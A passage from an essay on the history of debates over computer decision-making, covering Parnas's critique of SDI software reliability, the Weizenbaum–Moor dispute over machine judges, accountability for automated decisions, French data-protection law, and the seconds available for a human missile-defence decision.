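People do not pass such an examination either. Medical schools and airlines test specialist knowledge and skill, and assume the candidate will notice if something strange is going on. Thompson's answer was to ask of machines what we ask of people, which is to get by as a human being in ordinary life. He asked still more of a machine that would act as a judge. The standard is vague and very demanding, but its advantage is that no designer chooses what ordinary life will contain.

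### Parnas resigns

Smith wrote his paper for a medical congress against nuclear war that opened in Budapest on 28 June 1985. On the same day David Parnas, a computer scientist who had often worked for the American military, resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme nicknamed Star Wars. The panel advised on battle management, the assignment of sensors and weapons to targets during an attack. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays he sent with his resignation.

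Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The software would have to detect a launch, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, aim the weapons and check what they had hit. It would first attack missiles in the boost phase, while their engines were still burning. That meant acting within about 90 seconds, with almost no time for a person to authorise anything. A Pentagon study estimated that the programs would total 6 to 10 million lines of code.

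Parnas had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft. He did not oppose weapons research, and said that his conclusions had nothing to do with politics. He began by asking why software is less reliable than other engineering products. If a bridge has held a 10-tonne lorry and a 20-tonne lorry, an engineer can be fairly sure it will hold a 15-tonne one, because a small change in the load produces a small change in the strain. But a program that works with 10 missiles and with 20 may fail with 15, because some condition in the code happens to be true only in that case.

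The obvious remedy is to test every case, but even simple programs have too many. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study by Congress's technical advisers, repeated a calculation about the program that adds two numbers in an eight-digit calculator. Counting negatives, each number can take about 200 million values, which makes

200,000,000 × 200,000,000 = 40,000,000,000,000,000 pairs.

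Testing a calculator on every addition, subtraction, multiplication and division of two numbers of up to eight digits would take about 1.3 billion years at one test a second. Engineers trust the calculator because they understand arithmetic and can reason about the cases they have not tried. Nobody understood a battle in space well enough to reason that way about the software that would fight it.

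Parnas gave more specific reasons for distrusting the SDI software. Its designers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of an attack. They could not predict which of their own sensors and computers would survive, or how much work the remaining ones would have to do. A missile attack would also be over before anyone could correct the software. Military software usually became reliable after it went into service, when programmers flew out to ships by helicopter to correct it. In Vietnam they had left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers.

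He did not think better methods would save the project. In 1977 the Navy had asked him to rebuild one of its programs using the best academic techniques. The work was expected to take two to four years but was still going on. The techniques reduced errors without eliminating them, and they worked best for people who had built something similar before.

Parnas thought expert systems were worse than ordinary programs. Their builders added a rule whenever they found a case that the old rules had missed, and he wrote that "one never knows when the program will fail". They also could not copy the rules from a human expert, since none could reliably distinguish warheads from decoys in flight. Parnas did not think proofs of correctness would help either. The ones he had seen covered programs well under 500 lines, and even if size were no obstacle, he thought nobody could write a trustworthy specification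 of the battle. He considered himself as well qualified for the job as anyone he knew, and wrote that he could not do it even with unlimited resources.

### The replies

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought the critics were claiming too much. In his notes headed *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that "there is no law of computer science" that prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. In a letter of 31 July, McCarthy (1985) accused scientists who called reliable SDI software impossible of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against the project.

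McCarthy was right that no law of computer science rules out verification, and some critics did combine their technical objection with political ones. In *Statement on Star Wars*, Clark Thompson, Lawler and colleagues (1985) refused SDI money on behalf of eight computer scientists at Berkeley. They said that a defence reliable enough to protect the population was not feasible in the foreseeable future, and that a more limited one would speed up the arms race. But Parnas's argument did not depend on a law against verification, because a proof only compares a program with its specification, and he doubted that the specification would be right.

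Although Frederick Brooks had dissented from the Defense Science Board's enthusiasm for battlefield AI, he told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why existing methods could not produce the kind of software SDI needed. His opinion carried some weight because he had run one of the largest software projects in history. But it was somewhat at odds with his own advice to developers of any new kind of large system to "plan to throw one away", since the first version would be barely usable. Supporters could answer that the throwaway version would fail in simulation, but Parnas doubted that a simulation could be realistic enough to expose its flaws.

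The dispute soon reached a wider public. In June 1985 Jacky wrote about SDI's software in *The Atlantic*, in what he believed was the first popular article on the problem. Later that year four prominent computer scientists debated it at MIT, and *The New York Times* covered the debate.

The most substantial reply came from the Eastport Study Group, which advised the SDI office in 1985. The group conceded that the software would contain errors, as "all systems of useful complexity" do, and concentrated on limiting the damage. Early designs had used tight central coordination, so a fault at the centre could disable the whole system. Eastport proposed a looser structure, like a military chain of command, in which small groups of sensors and weapons would each fight in their own area and send only summaries upwards.

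Without perfect coordination, two groups might attack the same missile and waste shots. The Eastport group estimated that the system would therefore need about 20 percent more interceptors, so that 1,200 would do the work of 1,000 perfectly coordinated ones. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the group had not released the analysis behind this figure. Even if the system needed more interceptors than estimated, buying them to get simpler software could have been sensible.

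*Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that supported SDI, argued that the critics were attacking a centralised design that the Pentagon no longer preferred. It argued that smaller programs would be easier to write and test, and that a fault in one would not bring down the rest.

That answers part of the objection about complexity. But Borning had already pointed out in 1987, in response to Eastport's design, that a battle station working alone would have to do everything the whole system did, including telling warheads from decoys. The stations would also affect each other even if their computers did not communicate. When one destroyed a warhead, for example, the debris and radiation could confuse another's sensors, and no one could know how badly without a realistic battle.

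Decentralising also protects less against a mistake in the specification than against a broken part. If a thousand interceptors carry copies of a program whose designers forgot about the moon, all thousand have the same flaw. Different teams could write different programs for them, but the teams would still rely on many of the same assumptions about Soviet missiles.

The Heritage Foundation trusted simulated attacks as a test because, it reasoned, "a computer will not know whether a simulation is real or not" and so would have to treat every test as real. This is true, and it makes simulation a good way to check how the computer handles the attacks in the test. But simulation gives no information about an attack that the test's designers failed to imagine.

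### The assessment of 1988

Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment to examine the software as part of its wider study of SDI. The office defined a catastrophic failure as performance at 10 percent or less of the expected level. A defence designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. The office found "a significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It used "significant" to mean large enough to take seriously, and gave no number.

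It based this judgement largely on a comparison with other systems. Supporters of SDI often cited the American long-distance telephone network as proof that very large software could be dependable. The office compared both with SAFEGUARD, an earlier American missile defence system that never saw battle. Its main comparisons were these:

| Sign of a dependable system | SDI | SAFEGUARD | Telephone network |
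|---|---|---|---|
| People have used and abused it extensively | No | No | Yes |
| It works in a predictable environment | No | No | Yes |
| A failure costs little | No | No | Yes |
| Its requirements are stable | No | Yes | Yes |
| It has well-understood predecessors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Its developers follow a disciplined process | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

Designers of telephone switches at AT&T had told Congress that new equipment rarely worked reliably at first, despite rigorous testing. Their software had about one error per thousand lines when it entered the network. At that rate, a program of 6 to 10 million lines would start with 6,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would probably do little harm, and a telephone company can reroute calls while its engineers look for the rest.

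Officials in the SDI office disagreed. They expected the software problems to be manageable and pointed out that the armed forces had deployed other weapons without testing the complete system, including the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence. This was a fair point, but engineers can fire a single Minuteman across the Pacific and learn a good deal about the others. Aegis is a closer comparison because it also has to deal with an enemy's attack, but its designers could fire practice missiles at a ship.

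By mid-1987 the SDI office had committed about $276 million to battle management. By the assessment's count, this included $78 million for simulations and the technology to run them, but only $3.1 million for making hardware and software tolerate faults and $2.5 million for developing new methods of software engineering.

The assessment also allowed for a decision to deploy the system without knowing whether it would work. If the purpose was deterrence, a defence that passed all its peacetime tests might be enough, since Soviet planners could not be sure that it would fail either. If deterrence succeeded, nobody would ever find out whether the defence worked. This is a reasonable argument for a defensive system, provided its owners do not come to depend on it. It is much weaker for automatic launch on warning, which might start a war by mistake even when the other side was already deterred.

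### Does the argument prove too much?

Presidents cannot rehearse a nuclear war either. Exercises for leaders and officers include only what their planners have thought of, and no one can stage a real attack to see how well the participants would do. Requiring decision makers to pass a realistic test before receiving authority over nuclear weapons would therefore disqualify every human.

Thompson largely accepted this. Missiles in Europe could reach their targets in eight minutes, and he doubted that any system, "human, artifact or hybrid", could rationally decide in that time whether an attack was under way and launch a reply. Taken this way, the argument is an objection to launching on warning, whether humans, computers or both make the decision, and it supports Bruce Blair's proposal to wait a day before retaliating.

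If a country insists on deciding in eight minutes, the argument does not by itself show that a person should make the decision. Showing that requires comparing people with machines, and in the 1980s the evidence favoured people in one respect. People constantly deal with situations that nobody has listed for them. The officers of 1960 had not practised for a moonrise, and those of 1980 had not practised for a display that filled with random missiles, yet both groups worked out that something was wrong. Expert systems had no comparable record. The human record is only suggestive, however, because it comes mostly from calmer conditions than a nuclear crisis.

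The argument would also go too far if it ruled out every machine that has to work the first time, because some regularly do. The Office of Technology Assessment described NASA programs that calculated which way an unmanned spacecraft was pointing. They ran to between 50,000 and 125,000 lines and had to be ready before launch. They were dependable because each was a modest revision of one that had already worked, and because the laws of motion would be the same on the next flight. Trust therefore depends on whether people have enough experience with similar systems to know what to expect. SDI's designers had little such experience, particularly with the boost phase, and they faced an opponent who would try to make the next case different from earlier ones.

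### Proofs and general-purpose models in 2026

Parnas's complaint that proofs covered only tiny programs is now out of date. As of 2026, AI systems can write machine-checked proofs about real software, which used to take specialists years. Such proofs can rule out whole classes of mistake. For example, one could prove that a command post's computer never displays a missile count from a message that failed its error check, a guarantee that would have been useful at NORAD in 1980.

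Smith's question of whether the specification is right remains unresolved. In a 2020 column quoted in a post by egdaylight, the software safety specialist Nancy Leveson wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". She traced virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. Writing proofs faster doesn't fix those requirements, although an AI system that also checks them for gaps may find some that people have missed.

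General-purpose models weaken the 1985 argument more. A current model, asked what besides a missile might produce a strong radar echo near the horizon, can suggest the moon. Given the news, it can point out that the Soviet leader is in New York. Nobody has to list these considerations in advance. Thompson's claim that a machine could not bring in a normally irrelevant fact was true of the systems he knew but is no longer true of all machines.

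His paradox applies here. A great many people now use such models for ordinary work and conversation, which is the closest anyone has come to the test in ordinary life that Thompson proposed. This gives far better evidence than a laboratory test, because users constantly bring up things the developers never considered. But people don't face missile attacks in ordinary life, and good performance on millions of unfamiliar problems doesn't show that a model will recognise the one that matters in a nuclear crisis.

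Proof cannot easily fill that gap. To verify that a model will notice whatever turns out to be important, someone would first have to write down what is important, and people used a general-purpose model because nobody could do that. Testing is also difficult because testers need surprises that nobody has described before. The moonrise of 1960 is now a poor test question because a model has probably read about it, and once testers published a new surprise, later models could learn it too.

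## Are there decisions a computer should not make however well it performs?

The argument about testing would no longer hold if a computer were shown to decide better than people. Some critics would still have objected, because they thought certain decisions belonged to people for reasons that had little to do with error rates. One of their favourite examples was a judge passing sentence.

A judge usually has days or weeks to think, so nobody needs a machine for its speed. Officials could test a sentencing program on thousands of old case files, and higher courts could correct many of its mistakes. If it would still be wrong to let the program sentence people, the reason must be something other than reliability.

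### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became famous for ELIZA, a 1966 program that held typed conversations. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. The program understood nothing, and Weizenbaum worried that people thought it did. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) also quotes him on a more personal reason for speaking out. He was born in Germany and knew how German academics had behaved under Hitler. He felt he could not "sit by and watch" MIT behave in the same way.

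In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should never give computers certain tasks. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes him as saying that, however intelligent machines become, there are "some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans".

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to a hostile review, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no limit to the intelligence a computer might in principle reach. But he argued that a computer would learn from a different kind of experience, so its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs. A judge who sends a father to prison for five years has some idea of what it means to miss five years of a child's life. On Weizenbaum's view, a computer could store every fact about such an absence and still lack that idea.

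McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and Weizenbaum called the question "a monstrous obscenity". He granted that a computer could produce judicial sentences and psychiatric judgements, and that some might be correct, but argued that it would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

The same passage ends more mildly. Since nobody yet had a way to make computers wise, Weizenbaum wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". It is hard to hold both positions, because "now" would allow a wise machine to become a judge if anyone ever built one, and "always and necessarily" would not. The summary in Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* follows the stricter position, explaining that Weizenbaum separated deciding, a calculation that someone can program, from choosing, which takes human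 judgement and draws on emotion.

Another of Weizenbaum's arguments concerned the effect on the person being treated or judged. McCarthy saw no objection to psychotherapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and asked what the patients lost in return. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects. A defendant sentenced by a program might feel the same, even if the sentence was lenient.

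This seems the better argument because it does not depend on what a machine can know. But it is a prediction about how people will react, and Weizenbaum offered it as a belief that others might reject.

### Moor's reply

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, argued in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) that a computer's competence at a task is an empirical question, which he thought Weizenbaum had tried to settle by assertion. For most kinds of decision, nobody yet knew whether computers would one day match people.

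Moor explained how one might judge whether a computer is competent to make a decision. Some decisions, such as bets on horses, have clear standards, and with a long enough record of wins and losses the bettor's reasons hardly matter. Grading has fuzzier standards. No one can count how many of a professor's grades were "correct", so an examiner has to look at the professor's reasons for them. The same is true of criminal sentencing. Moor could imagine a computer justifying a sentence with anything from detailed precedents to "a superb philosophical theory of justice". If experts thought its reasons were as good as those of the best judges, he saw no grounds for calling it incompetent.

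He also answered the complaint that the computer would be an outsider. A visiting doctor may know nothing of a community's customs and still treat its infections better than anyone who lives there. If an outsider lacks information, someone can supply it. The comparison works well for infections but less well for sentencing, where people disagree about whether all the relevant knowledge is information that someone could supply.

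Moor did not especially trust computers. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided to lay off a fifth of the staff, when the computer had only listed the fifth with the least seniority. He thought people should not accept "the computer says so" as a reason unless someone had rigorously tested the computer's competence. He was particularly worried about people accepting it when computers helped decide whether to launch missiles.

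He then considered three rules that sound sensible and argued that each could do harm:

| Proposed rule | Moor's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Computers should never make decisions that people want to make | People might enjoy making medical decisions that a computer could make far better, saving many lives |
| Computers should never make decisions that people make more competently | Some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth a loss of competence |
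| Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override | If computers drove cars more safely, and accidents soared whenever people took over, it could be better to prevent them from taking over |

The driving example challenges the human veto as well as the human in the loop. Suppose that 40,000 people a year die when humans drive, 5,000 when computers drive, and 8,000 when computers drive but passengers can take control. Letting passengers take control then results in 3,000 more deaths a year, and anyone who insists on that right has to explain why it is worth that many deaths. Moor's general point was that deciding to refuse a more competent machine also harms people.

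The only prohibition he kept was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them come first. We can check any other decision by asking whether it serves those goals, but we have nothing further to check the goals themselves against. He thought this would leave computers a very wide range of decisions, because people rarely change their basic values.

### A judge's sense of responsibility

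Human judges are not very consistent. In a study published in 1974, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 federal judges in the north-eastern United States identical case files and asked what sentence each would impose. For one extortionist, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. A program that gave the same sentence for the same file, with reasons that experienced lawyers accepted, would remove this variation. Moor's argument is strong here, because keeping the human judges would mean that some people spent many extra years in prison because of which judge heard their case.

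Henry Thompson argued that the program would lack part of what makes a good judge. In his 1985 paper, which also made the argument about testing, he wrote that we rely on a judge's humanity "to temper justice with mercy". Judges cannot help being influenced by what they share with the people in front of them. They also bear responsibility for the sentence, and Thompson believed that this responsibility affects the sentence "in a crucial, albeit ineffable, manner". He concluded that AI researchers should study the spiritual side of human nature, which he thought was the source of moral feeling.

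If Thompson was right, a judge is already responsible for a sentence while she is working it out. Knowing that she will have to live with sending someone to prison may lead her to read the file again or doubt a witness she found convincing. A program can reduce sentences by a fifth whenever the defendant has small children, but the reduction resembles mercy only if somebody meant it as mercy.

Moor could reply that if a sense of responsibility changes the sentences a judge gives, lawyers could compare the judge's sentences and reasons with the program's and see which were better. If it doesn't change them, it is hard to say why the defendant should prefer the judge.

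Responsibility can also make judges worse. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon found in 2004 that elected trial judges in Pennsylvania gave longer sentences as their next election approached. Those judges were responding to the fact that they would have to answer to voters. Thompson was thinking of conscience rather than voters, but a judge may feel pressure from both.

The best answer on Thompson's side is to accept that the program might do just as well and object anyway. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* takes this position, arguing that a computer without consciousness or feeling cannot grasp the full weight of a moral reason, even if its decisions would be morally no worse than a person's. We know that torture is wrong partly because we have felt pain. Most judges have never been in prison, but they have been frightened and have missed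 people they love, which helps them understand what a prison sentence means.

However, Weizenbaum's word "alien" has become harder to defend. It suited programs that contained only what their builders had typed in. A current language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including novels, letters and court judgments, and it can write reasons for a prison sentence that many readers would find humane. This doesn't prove that it understands what prison is like. But Weizenbaum's argument depends on the computer's grounds being ones that no human being should accept, and a model's stated reasons are often the same ones a person would give. Whether those reasons actually produced its answer is a separate and difficult question.

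Moor's own prohibition is also hard to apply to criminal sentencing. Suppose that 100 offenders each have a 30 percent chance of committing another serious crime within two years. Keeping all of them in prison for those years would prevent about 30 of them from committing one, but would also lock up about 70 people who would not have. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much public safety matters compared with liberty, which facts about the offenders cannot determine. Moor wanted people to set priorities of this kind, but a program cannot recommend a sentence without one.

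The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2025) made this general objection in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*. She argued that computers cannot be kept out of choosing values, because values are intertwined with the decisions they make. Moor had noticed something similar by 1985. Bruce Sesnovich (1986) reviewed the October 1985 issue of the journal *Metaphilosophy*, which was devoted to computer ethics, for the Boston chapter of CPSR. In his review, *Computer Ethics*, he reported Moor's warning about "invisible programming values", a programmer's judgements that are hidden in the program.

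A legislature could specify how much liberty to give up for a given gain in safety and require the program to apply that rule. This would satisfy Moor in simple cases. But judges regularly meet cases in which these values conflict in ways the legislature never considered, such as that of a dying offender who is still dangerous. A program that had to settle those conflicts would be setting priorities. A strict reading of Moor's prohibition would therefore exclude machine judges altogether, although he had said that one might be competent, while a loose reading would exclude almost nothing.

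### Who answers for the machine's decision?

A judge also has to answer to other people. An appeal court can examine the judge's reasons, and a corrupt judge can go to prison. Neither check works on a program. "One cannot sue a computer," as Moor put it, and switching it off would do little to satisfy someone it had wrongly imprisoned. If a program replaces the judge, perhaps nobody will answer for the sentence.

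This objection would apply even to a program that made very few mistakes, since those few would still have victims. It also has a practical side, because people who expect to explain their failures take more trouble to avoid them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* quotes the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called accountability "a powerful tool for bringing about better practices".

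Two papers in the 1985 issue of *Metaphilosophy* discussed whether the computer itself could be morally responsible for its decisions. John Snapper considered well-designed computers that worked properly but still made errors, in which case there might be no careless programmer to blame. He thought such a machine could make deliberate choices. But Aristotle had held that what we feel about an action afterwards, such as regret, helps determine whether we did it voluntarily. A computer has no regrets, so Snapper concluded that it could not be morally responsible.

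He thought the law could still hold it liable in civil cases, though not in criminal ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he proposed something like malpractice insurance for computers, which would pay any damages a court ordered. If a program made one harmful error in 10,000 decisions and courts awarded $200,000 for each error, the insurer would have to charge at least $20 a decision. Halving the number of errors would save $10 a decision, so whoever paid the premiums would have a reason to improve the program.

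The scheme would compensate victims without a long search for the guilty programmer. It suits harms that money can roughly repair, but no insurer could cover a nuclear war. Someone wrongly imprisoned for ten years may want the money and will probably also want a person to explain and apologise.

William Bechtel went further than Snapper and thought that a computer embedded in an environment and able to adapt to it might one day bear responsibility itself. He drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can properly treat a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so explains its behaviour. In a passage that Sesnovich quoted, Bechtel reasoned that such a computer would seem to have every human trait relevant to responsibility. Its builders would still have to answer for preparing it to take responsibility.

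Adapting to an environment does not seem enough to make a machine blameworthy. A thermostat with a memory adapts, but nobody would blame it for a cold house. People can accept blame, resent it or try to make amends, whereas retraining does not obviously have any such effect on a machine. Bechtel may have been right about some future machine, but that did not help anyone deciding in 1985 whether to hand over a task to an existing one.

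Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, thought it was a mistake to look for responsibility inside the machine. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), they described language as a way of making commitments. When a clerk says a parcel will arrive on Thursday, the customer can hold the clerk to it. If a computer prints the same sentence, the commitment comes from the people who produced the system. A passage quoted in *Lessons from Terry Winograd* warns against treating the machine as the one making the commitment, "thereby concealing the source of responsibility".

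On this account, delegation can hide responsibility but doesn't destroy it. This supports the usual reply to the accountability argument, that designers and commanders remain answerable. An officer who switches on an automatic missile defence has decided to let it fire. A justice minister who installs a sentencing program has decided how thousands of people will be sentenced, and can lose office over it. The philosopher John Ladd added in 1989 that when people share responsibility, one person's being responsible does not excuse the others.

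In practice, responsibility often gets lost. The programmer who made the mistake did not harm anyone directly, and the operator who caused the harm did not know about the mistake. Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands". For example, NORAD's commander could not say who or what had caused the false alarm of November 1979. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for software with a large effect on people, which would make the owner pay for the harm whether or not anyone could prove carelessness.

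Machines that learn have strengthened the accountability argument. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be able to predict what such a machine will do, so it can be unfair to blame its makers for a particular action. He called this a "responsibility gap". *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes how hard it is to make a clear case against either the institutions that use a system or the programmers who built it. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow, 2025) mentions decisions about who goes to prison among those that keep the debate going.

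But someone chose to use a machine that nobody could predict, and that person is accountable for the choice. Someone who releases a tiger in a park is responsible for the attack even if no one knew whom it would bite. The gap in responsibility is real for a particular decision but much smaller for the choice to delegate. The accountability argument therefore supports naming, before a system starts work, a person who will answer for it and has the power to stop using it, but it does not establish that a person must approve each decision.

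That remedy does little for nuclear weapons. The threat of being held responsible later can make a minister or an insurer more careful about ordinary harms, but after an accidental nuclear war there might be no court, or anyone else, left to hold people responsible.

### A limit in French law

By the time Moor published his paper, France had barred computers from making some decisions. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a government project called SAFARI, which would have let officials link their files on each person through a single identification number. The outcry led to a commission of inquiry and then to the data protection act of 6 January 1978.

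Article 2 covered decisions that involve assessing human conduct. It prohibited courts from basing such a decision on automatic processing that produced a profile of the person or their personality. Government offices and private companies could consider such a profile, but could not base the decision on it alone.

The article made no exception for accurate profiles. A court could not defend its use of a sentencing program by showing that the program predicted better than its judges. This made the article the kind of moral limit Weizenbaum wanted, and Moor would have had to ask whether anyone suffered because of it. The text gives no reason for the limit, so someone could support it either because a person deserves to be judged by another person or because somebody ought to be answerable for the judgment. The next article fitted the second reason more closely, because it gave people the right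 to know and challenge the information and reasoning in automatic processing whose results were used against them.

French law still contains the prohibition for courts, in a revised form. The weaker rule, against relying on a computer alone, spread to the rest of the European Union through a directive in 1995 and then through the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. The regulation covers automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, but allows exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent.

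American courts had no such rule. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled on the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen a commercial program's estimate of his risk of reoffending. The court held that a judge could consider the score as long as it did not determine the sentence. Article 2 would have kept the score out of the judge's reasoning entirely. That is a much clearer instruction, because it is hard to tell how far a score has influenced a judge who has read it.

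The European Court of Justice faced a similar problem in 2023, when a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating a score was an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. A company could therefore no longer avoid the rule on automated decisions just by having someone else issue the refusal.

Article 2 protected people from automatic judgements of their character, so it did not apply to a computer deciding whether an infrared flash was a missile, however many lives depended on the decision.

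## How did Congress come to require a human decision in missile defence?

In December 1987, Congress passed an amendment barring federal agencies from developing a defence that could open fire on rising missiles without a person's decision. The amendment attracted little notice, and the Pentagon did not object, because its officials said a person would be making the decision anyway. By the Pentagon's figures, that person might have had 28 seconds to decide.

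### Why the first minutes mattered

After Reagan's speech of March 1983, the Pentagon asked more than 50 scientists and engineers, led by the former NASA administrator James Fletcher, whether the missile defence he wanted was feasible. The public summary of their work, the Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), divided a missile's flight into four phases. In the boost phase, the main engines burn. In the post-boost phase, a small platform called a bus releases the warheads and decoys, which coast through space during midcourse and fall back through the atmosphere in the terminal phase.

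A missile is easiest to hit during the boost phase, when it is still climbing fairly slowly, its exhaust is very bright, and all its warheads are in one place. Fletcher's team expected that a future Soviet missile might carry tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys, so destroying one booster could spare the later defences 100 targets or more.

The largest attack the team considered involved more than 3,000 missiles carrying 30,000 warheads. If each missile also released 100 decoys, the defence would have to track and sort 330,000 objects in midcourse. If it destroyed nine-tenths of the missiles while their engines were burning, 33,000 would remain to be tracked and sorted.

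The team also thought that several imperfect layers of defence would probably cost less than one nearly perfect layer. If each of three layers missed 10 percent of the warheads that reached it, the layers would cut 30,000 warheads to 3,000, then 300, then 30. But if the commander hesitated and the first layer destroyed nothing, the other two would let 300 warheads through. The number would probably be much higher, because those two layers would face ten times as many targets as their designers had planned for.

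Opponents also thought the first minutes were important. Time's *A panel shoots down Star Wars* reported that a panel of critics called the shield "unattainable" and argued that protecting the whole population depended on intercepting missiles just after launch. They estimated that if just 5 percent of the Soviet missiles got through, as many as 60 million Americans could die. A delay in giving the order to fire could therefore lead to many deaths, which was the best argument for letting a computer give it.

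### The hearing of April 1984

At a Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 25 April 1984, two Democratic senators, Paul Tsongas of Massachusetts and Joe Biden of Delaware, asked whether a computer would make the decision in missile defence. The administration's witnesses included George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, and Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA. The committee published the record as *Strategic defense and anti-satellite weapons* (1984).

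The senators asked how long the United States would have to decide whether to fire its weapons in space, and whether anyone could realistically notify the president in time for an informed decision. Cooper dismissed this as hypothetical. In Roland and Shiman's account, he grew more irritated as they persisted, called Tsongas's argument spurious and suggested that Biden was turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden said Cooper had convinced him that "I don't want the program in the hands of a man like you".

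Cooper had a point, because nobody could give the senators an exact figure for weapons that had not been designed. But he could have given them an upper limit of five minutes. The engines of a Soviet missile burned for no longer than that, whatever the Americans built, and the defence had to detect the launch, decide to fire and reach the missile within that time.

### Twenty-eight seconds

By 1988 the Pentagon had figures. The Christian Science Monitor's *People in the 'star wars' cockpit* reported an SDI time line in which the space-based interceptors, small rockets waiting in orbit, would leave about 58 seconds after the Soviet missiles began to rise. American sensors would not register the attack until about 30 seconds after it began. The commander would therefore have

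58 − 30 = 28 seconds

to decide that the attack was real and switch on the defence.

General James Abrahamson, the head of the SDI programme, gave a more relaxed estimate in a letter to Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas. He expected very little "boost phase performance degradation" if someone made the decision between 40 and 100 seconds after launch. That would leave between 10 and 70 seconds to decide after the sensors' first report.

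The defence could tolerate the longer delay only if the Soviet engines burned for long enough. The interceptors needed at least two minutes to reach their targets. The table shows the interceptors' earliest possible arrival times, assuming they left as soon as the decision was made.

| Interceptors leave | Earliest arrival | Engines burn for 5 minutes | Engines burn for 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
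| 58 seconds after launch | 178 seconds | 122 seconds to spare | 2 seconds to spare |
| 100 seconds after launch | 220 seconds | 80 seconds to spare | 40 seconds too late |

Abrahamson's claim is plausible for missiles that burned for five minutes. Against missiles with shorter burn times, a defence that waited until 100 seconds could have lost its whole first layer. Some of the late interceptors might still have hit the bus before it released all its warheads and decoys, but each one released would have reduced the benefit of hitting it. The Soviet Union could also have built missiles that burned more quickly. If the engines stopped within two minutes, interceptors of this kind would arrive too late even if they left at the moment of launch, so a faster decision could not help.

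Even against slow missiles, a delay would put some targets out of range. The two departure times differ by 42 seconds, in which an interceptor travelling at six kilometres a second covers about 250 kilometres. Many interceptors would already be in the wrong part of their orbits, so losing 250 kilometres of reach would matter.

Lasers would have given the commander more time because their beams cross 3,000 kilometres in a hundredth of a second. In *Statement on the President's Strategic Defense Initiative*, the chairman of one of Fletcher's panels told Congress in March 1984 that such weapons were essential to stopping missiles shortly after launch. He wanted them to have a long range and a high rate of fire because the defence would have little time to cover a large area.

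A laser has to attack its targets one after another. Suppose it needs two seconds for each missile and can start 30 seconds after launch, when the sensors report. If the missiles burn for five minutes, it has 270 seconds and can destroy 135 of them. If the commander takes a minute to think, it can destroy only 105. In any case, the planners expected to deploy the slower rockets first.

### What the commander would know

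The interceptors would launch about 14 minutes before radar could confirm the attack, so the commander would have to rely on infrared satellites. On 3 June 1980, when NORAD could compare satellite and radar data, it took about three minutes from the first false display to report that all was clear. On the SDI time line, the interceptors would have launched more than two minutes before that report.

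Pentagon officials answered that a complete surprise was very unlikely. The Christian Science Monitor reported that they expected the commander to have seen signs of a coming attack for days or weeks, such as rising political tension or movements of conventional forces. The commander would then be at the right desk and alert to a Soviet missile attack, but would still have only 28 seconds. The same signs would also make a false alarm easier to believe, as Borning had warned.

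In 1982 High Frontier, a private group that campaigned for missile defence, had proposed an even more drastic way to gain time, a similar shield whose interceptors would launch *before* the Soviet missiles did. A president could spend hours deciding whether to launch them, but the evidence would be preparations for an attack that Soviet leaders might still call off.

Firing interceptors by mistake would do less direct harm than launching nuclear missiles by mistake. If the flash that prompted the shot turned out to be sunlight on a cloud, the interceptors would fly through empty space. That is a good reason to accept weaker evidence for firing them than for launching nuclear missiles on warning, and perhaps to give computers more of the decision.

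It does not make a mistake harmless, however. The flash might come from a rocket carrying cosmonauts. The defence might use up interceptors it would need an hour later. Soviet officers would also see many American weapons leaving their orbits without knowing why. In one concept in the Fletcher summary, the interceptors' main job was to protect American sensors from anti-satellite weapons, and attacking missiles was secondary. Weapons that could do either might also be able to destroy Soviet satellites, including those that watched for an American attack. If Soviet leaders thought they were about to lose their warning system, they might fire their missiles while they still could.

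### What the planners left to people

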